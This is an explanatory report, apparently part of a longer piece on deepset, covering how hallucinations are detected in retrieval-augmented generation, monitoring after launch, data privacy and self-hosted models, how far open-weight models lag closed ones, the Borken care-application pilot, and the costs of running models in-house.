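A detector with an F1 score in the sixties can still be useful. Suppose 150 of 1,000 answers contain unsupported claims, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 45 sound answers. Its F1 is about 63. If the company withholds everything flagged, the share of bad answers that users see falls from 15% to about 7%, but users also lose 45 good answers. That may be an excellent result for an internal search tool, but 60 unflagged errors would be far too many for a system that tells customers how much medicine to take.

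*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that human annotators found hallucinations in about four in five of the answers its detector flagged, but that the detector missed 203 others. The automatic judges that assessed the repaired answers often disagreed with one another.

When a model judges an answer sentence by sentence, longer answers are more likely to contain a misjudged sentence. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), a human annotator checked 492 sentences from summaries against their sources. Labels from the best model judge, Qwen3-32B, differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, and labels from the worst differed on up to 29%. If a judge mislabels one sentence in ten and its errors are independent, it will mislabel at least one sentence in 41% of five-sentence answers.

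How well a detector spots unsupported answers depends on the method as well as the model. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, had a second model process the passages, the question and the answer, then trained a simple classifier on that model's internal values. With all four models they tried, this worked considerably better than asking the same model whether the passages supported the answer. Earlier detectors of this kind used the internal values of the LLM that wrote the answer, so they stopped working when a company changed its LLM. A separate model suits Pietsch's pipeline of exchangeable components much better.

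The evidence for using a language model as a judge is more favourable when a team wants to score a whole system. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts and a judge based on GPT-5.1 rated how faithful 50 answers were to their passages. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.96, and the judge's scores correlated with each expert's at more than 0.77. The judge was slightly too lenient, by 0.02 and 0.06 points on average. A small constant bias largely cancels out when a team compares two versions of a pipeline, so such a judge is better at choosing between versions than at deciding whether a single answer can go to a customer.

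Reference answers seem to make it easier for a model to judge other answers. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), a model judge had the correct answers to questions about videos and matched the human verdict 95.8% of the time. The human raters could see the judge's decision before they gave their own, which probably raised the figure.

Human ratings are a good standard only if the raters agree. They usually do when the task is clear. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, nine annotators had an average correlation of 0.97 across 300 responses. A company can therefore have a few experts rate a sample of its own answers and measure how far its detector's scores differ from theirs.

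### Feedback from users and quality after launch

In his abstract for Berlin Buzzwords, Pietsch proposed collecting feedback from end users to assess answers. deepset's interface has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for this, and Lucka likewise advised teams to find out early what users think of the model's behaviour. Users ask questions that developers would not have put in a test set, and they notice when an answer is correct but useless.

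In their talk *It Works on My Machine*, Prexl and Rust (2026) describe applications that do well on tests and metrics but that users then report as broken. They say this happens more often than developers expect, and that one cause is that developers and users have different ideas of what "working" means. For example, an answer can have a groundedness score of 0.95 and still be no help to an engineer who wanted a part number and got three accurate paragraphs about the part.

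User feedback is much less useful for catching hallucinations because, as Pietsch warned in his RedMonk interview, users may not spot a confident mistake. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer will often give a convincing falsehood a thumbs-up. Source links help only the users who open them. The two experts who agreed so closely on 50 answers had the passages in front of them and were asked to compare, unlike most customers.

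Testing before launch is also not enough, because documents change, users start asking about new products, and providers update their models. In *Building the Next Generation of AI Tools*, Pietsch gave this only half a sentence, about how deepset's platform lets teams observe quality over time. The dashboard develops that idea more fully.

Small samples can make such a dashboard misleading. The score of 0.64 in deepset's example came from 74 queries, so chance alone could move it by up to about 11 points either way. The line in the chart rises from below 0.6 to above 0.8 within two weeks, but with only about six queries a day, the rise may be due to chance. A team that changed its prompt during that time could easily conclude, wrongly, that the change had improved the answers.

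Regularly checking a random sample of answers catches some of the errors that both users and detectors miss. An expert could compare 50 answers a week with their source passages, including answers that no user had complained about and the detector had passed. The expert's corrections would then become reference answers for the next test.

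## Data privacy and the case for self-hosted models

Most businesses that use an LLM send their text to the company that runs it. This worried a legal publisher who contacted deepset a few days before Christmas 2022. He owned a family business that was more than 100 years old and a leader in its market. Pietsch told RedMonk that ChatGPT reminded the publisher of the arrival of the internet. The publisher insisted on a meeting before the end of the year, and deepset took the opportunity.

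A legal publisher makes its money from its texts. Governor asked what advantage such a firm would keep if everyone spent their time making OpenAI better. Pietsch did not say what deepset built for the man, if anything, so the story illustrates the worry but not a solution.

### What the data allows

Pietsch answered that the data behind a use case "always dictates what kind of model you can choose". He had heard much the same from banks, private equity firms and aircraft makers. OpenAI was "perfectly fine" for some of their uses, but they would not give out the data for more interesting ones closer to their core business. Often that data could not even leave their own network. He added that the questions can be as sensitive as the documents, because a private equity firm reveals its interest in a takeover target by asking a model about it.

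Sensitive data rules out some models, but companies still choose among the rest on cost and quality. Companies also mean different things when they say they can't send data to a provider. If a law forbids the transfer, no discount or promise will help, but if management distrusts the provider, a better contract might.

Even data protection law does not settle which services may be used for each kind of data. In spring 2026 Germany's digital ministry (BMDS) ran 20 AI pilots with 19 municipalities. The ministry's *Deutschland kann KI* reports that some of them approved certain outside cloud storage services on data protection grounds, while others could not use the same services for the same purpose. Some pilots avoided the question by testing with invented records.

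### Why retrieval does not solve the problem

Even if a company keeps its document store on its own server, the retrieved passages go to whoever runs the LLM, because they are part of the prompt. Pietsch acknowledged that data sovereignty was an issue for retrieval as well as for plain questions to OpenAI.

Preparing the documents can expose even more data than answering questions, because the embedding model has to process every passage. If an outside service does this, it receives the whole collection, including files that nobody will ever ask about. In *What Breaks When You Build AI Under Sovereignty Constraints* (2026), Bilge Yücel, a developer relations engineer at deepset, gives the example of a European organisation that keeps its database in Europe but sends its documents to an embedding service in Virginia. Quality checks can also expose data, because a groundedness detector needs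 both the answer and the passages, and an outside provider that runs it receives them too.

### Where the model can run

The table compares the main options, assuming that the embedding model and any detectors run in the same place as the LLM.

| Option | What leaves the organisation | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's public service | Documents for embedding, questions and retrieved passages | The provider, which may also store the text or train on it, depending on its terms |
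| A contract with no data retention | The same text | The provider while it processes the text, but it promises to keep no copy |
| A contract with regional storage | The same text, which the provider stores in an agreed region | The provider, and possibly authorities with power over it |
| A private cloud | The same text, sent to a reserved part of a cloud | The organisation's administrators and, depending on the set-up, the cloud operator |
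| The organisation's own servers | Nothing, unless a component calls an outside service | Its own administrators and anyone who breaks in |
| A network cut off from the internet | Nothing over the internet | People with access to the site and its machines |

A promise not to train on customers' data is the least a business should ask for. According to BMDS, all the start-ups in the German pilots gave one in their contracts. Such a promise would have addressed the publisher's fear of improving someone else's product, but it would not fulfil a bank's duty to keep a client's file secret, because the provider still receives the text. A no-retention contract goes further because a later break-in cannot expose deleted text, but the customer normally has to trust the provider to delete it.

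Storing data in Frankfurt does not determine where the model processes it or which country's courts can give the provider orders. Yücel warned about the US CLOUD Act, under which providers subject to American jurisdiction may have to hand over data they control, even if it is stored in Europe. AI Engineer's written version of the talk adds that the Act does not allow unrestricted access. It also corrects her statement that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Europeans' data should stay in Europe. The law permits transfers abroad under certain safeguards. A European firm that uses an American service is therefore not automatically breaking the law, but it accepts a risk that it cannot remove by itself.

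Running everything in-house keeps data away from an outside model provider, but it doesn't stop colleagues from seeing files they have no right to see, which Yücel also counts as a breach of data sovereignty. A locally run agent with a web search tool can still put confidential details into its search queries.

### Pietsch's forecast of many models

In the winter after ChatGPT's release, Pietsch felt that OpenAI was going to dominate the market, but by April 2023 he no longer thought so. He told RedMonk that OpenAI would do well but could not meet every company's requirements, especially on data. He expected that "in one year from now" the market would be split into segments, like the cloud market, and companies would use several models, as they already used several cloud providers. This would also benefit deepset, whose software matters more to customers that use several models.

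His other reason was that free alternatives were appearing quickly. He named Alpaca and Vicuna, which university researchers had built on Meta's LLaMA models. He said that training many such models was "not as expensive as one might think", because the fine-tuning had cost only $300 or $400. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of examples. Meta had already paid for the far more expensive training that produced LLaMA.

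Pietsch knew the difference, since he mentioned that the models were based on LLaMA and had begun to contrast the two budgets when Governor interrupted him. But a listener could easily have concluded that a company could create its own ChatGPT for $400. That figure also excludes the cost of running the model. Meta had released the original LLaMA for research only, so the legal publisher could not have put Alpaca into a product. Businesses benefit from cheap fine-tuning only as long as someone else trains a good model and lets them use it.

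Several companies now do, and the forecast that there would be no monopoly was right. In a review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the provider's service, and described the market for open-weight models as far more crowded.

The open-weight models also trail closed models by only a few months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, found that the best open model it covered, GLM-5.2, matched a score that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. At the end of 2024, the lag was nearly ten months. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

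These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A company's contracts and manuals are more like a private test, since model developers have normally not seen them, so the longer estimate may be the better guide for a business.

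The other half of the forecast, that companies would mix models, is harder to judge. Some organisations clearly do. A German academic chat service that Kunkel (2025) presented offers 18 open models and ten paid ones. The ministry classified four of the nine suppliers in the German pilots as having sovereign, independent designs, three as having hybrid ones and two as heavily dependent on particular providers. BMDS now wants software that works with any model for the nationwide roll-out, which is close to what Pietsch advised in 2023. But universities and public authorities have unusually strong reasons to avoid dependence, and a typical company may use one provider for nearly everything.

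### From data privacy to "sovereign" AI

In 2023 Pietsch talked about "data sovereignty", meaning control over where data goes. Since then, deepset has used "sovereignty" more broadly. Yücel defines sovereign AI as an organisation's ability to design, deploy and operate AI systems on its own terms. For engineers, she says, this means control over data, models, infrastructure and operations. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers but needs the supplier to repair it would control its data but not its operations.

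The wider meaning reflects a real problem, because a provider that never misuses a document can still raise its prices or suffer an outage. It also suits deepset's marketing. In March 2025, deepset (2025) announced a design for AI agents with the chipmaker Nvidia and promised that customers could run them "with sovereignty", either in deepset's cloud or on their own infrastructure. By 2026 the company's slogan was *Sovereign AI starts with Haystack*, and that November it also presented its tools for tracking the cost of agents as part of digital sovereignty.

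deepset announced several offers for different degrees of control in October 2026, as its news page records. On 15 October its platform became available on STACKIT, the cloud of the Schwarz Group, the German retailer behind Lidl. An authority that uses it still sends its data to an outside company, but to a European one. On 21 October deepset published a design, again with Nvidia, for agents that improve themselves and can run in "air-gapped" networks, meaning networks with no connection to the internet. Five days later it announced that it was developing a cloud for classified information with the security company secunet and the software company Red Hat.

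The closed-network design can keep documents away from every outside provider, including Nvidia, but the customer still depends on Nvidia for models and software. This dependence is a smaller risk than sending the documents out, because the customer can keep running a model it has already downloaded. deepset also sells its platform on AWS Marketplace as *Haystack Enterprise Platform*, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Whether a Haystack application is sovereign therefore depends on how the customer installs it.

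Pietsch's colleagues have made most of the public case for sovereignty, especially Yücel and Milos Rusic, deepset's chief executive. Pietsch made his own detailed argument in 2023. He had a 15-minute slot at AI_dev Europe in Amsterdam on 28 August 2025, but the programme entry has no title or summary.

### The Borken pilot

The district of Borken, in north-western Germany, tested deepset's platform in the ministry's programme from March to May 2026, using it on applications for help with the cost of long-term care. These applications typically run to 100 pages and sometimes to 300. They often arrive as unsorted scans, and caseworkers have to separate bank statements from official letters before they can start the review. The number of applications had risen by 25% in four years, the district's head of IT, Andre Funke, told Metz and Hosan (2026) in *deepset & Agentic AI*, a newspaper article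 that deepset translated.

deepset built three agents and three fixed workflows. They split and name the documents, check whether anything is missing, draft requests for it, and search the bank statements for suspicious transactions in past years. At critical points a person has to approve the text before it goes out.

According to BMDS, total processing time fell by 20%, and the time spent on the automated steps fell by 35%. If the other steps took as long as before, the automated steps had made up about 57% of the original time. deepset says in its summary above the translated article that the platform reduces the work by one-third, but that is roughly the figure for the automated steps alone.

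The 20% measures only speed. Accuracy was 76.7% for sorting and naming documents and 60% for the review of applicants' assets, against a target of more than 90%. The ministry does not explain how it counted errors or how many the caseworkers caught. An overlooked transfer could lead the district to pay for someone who isn't entitled to help, and a wrongly flagged one could delay help for someone who is. The ministry warns of "automation bias", people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without thinking.

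The evaluation also gives no number of applications for Borken and describes no comparison group. It may understate what a finished system could save, because many of the pilots lacked connections to the authorities' existing software and had to use manual workarounds. Another supplier in the programme, myo, worked on the same kind of application by helping applicants submit complete forms. At its test sites, working time fell by 31%, from 260 to 180 minutes, and the total time to a result fell from 85 to 47 days. The sites differed, so this doesn't prove that myo's method is better, but it suggests that part of the delay arises before any caseworker opens the file.

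The Borken project also provides little evidence about self-hosting, because the evaluation doesn't identify the model or where it ran. In July, Funke said the district was still at the pilot stage and wanted to move to live operation. deepset's partner Materna claimed in September that municipalities were using Haystack in production, but deepset still called Borken a pilot in November.

### What self-hosting costs

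Powerful open-weight models need expensive hardware. BMDS expects authorities that run them locally to need dedicated GPU clusters with memory in the terabyte range. Smaller models run on cheaper machines but are usually weaker. The best open model lags closed models by only a short time, but an organisation that can't afford to run it may be further behind.

Whether the expense pays off depends on volume. In Borken, a 75-page application used about 1.3 million tokens, with system costs of about $1. If an outside provider charges that much and a suitable server costs $10,000 a month, including its share of an administrator's time, a district would need 10,000 care applications a month to break even. Saving money is therefore a poor reason for a small authority to buy its own hardware. Sharing can reduce the expense. Rusic told Metz and Hosan that deepset wants one secure location from which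 municipalities can use a finished application as a service, but each municipality would then have to trust an outside operator again.

According to Yücel, a team that moves an existing application in-house also has to write new prompts, create new quality tests and run the servers, which the cloud provider used to do. If only the private data moves, the team may end up with two databases and have to decide which one to search for each question. Haystack's common interfaces reduce the changes to the code, but the team still needs GPUs and people who can repair them at night.

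An organisation that runs its own servers is also responsible for securing them. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The test was on a browser, but the same method could work on other software whose fixes are public, including model servers. A company that installs updates once a quarter may be safer with a competent cloud provider. Disconnecting the network from the internet blocks many attacks, but it also makes updates slower and more laborious.

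The best reply to these drawbacks is that many tasks do not need the strongest model. A model that trails by four months can do roughly what the best one could do four months ago, which may be enough for a task such as sorting incoming mail. The newsletter Interconnects describes "incredible cost-reductions" once an open model can handle a task, although its author still pays for the best closed models. Its post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automation.

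Repetitive office work is not always easy for a language model. The Borken system missed its target even for sorting documents, and did worse on the asset review. A bank that wants to keep its client files in-house should first test an open-weight model on a few hundred of them. If the model fails, the bank can buy better hardware to run a larger one, remove the clients' details and use an outside model, or leave the task to its staff.
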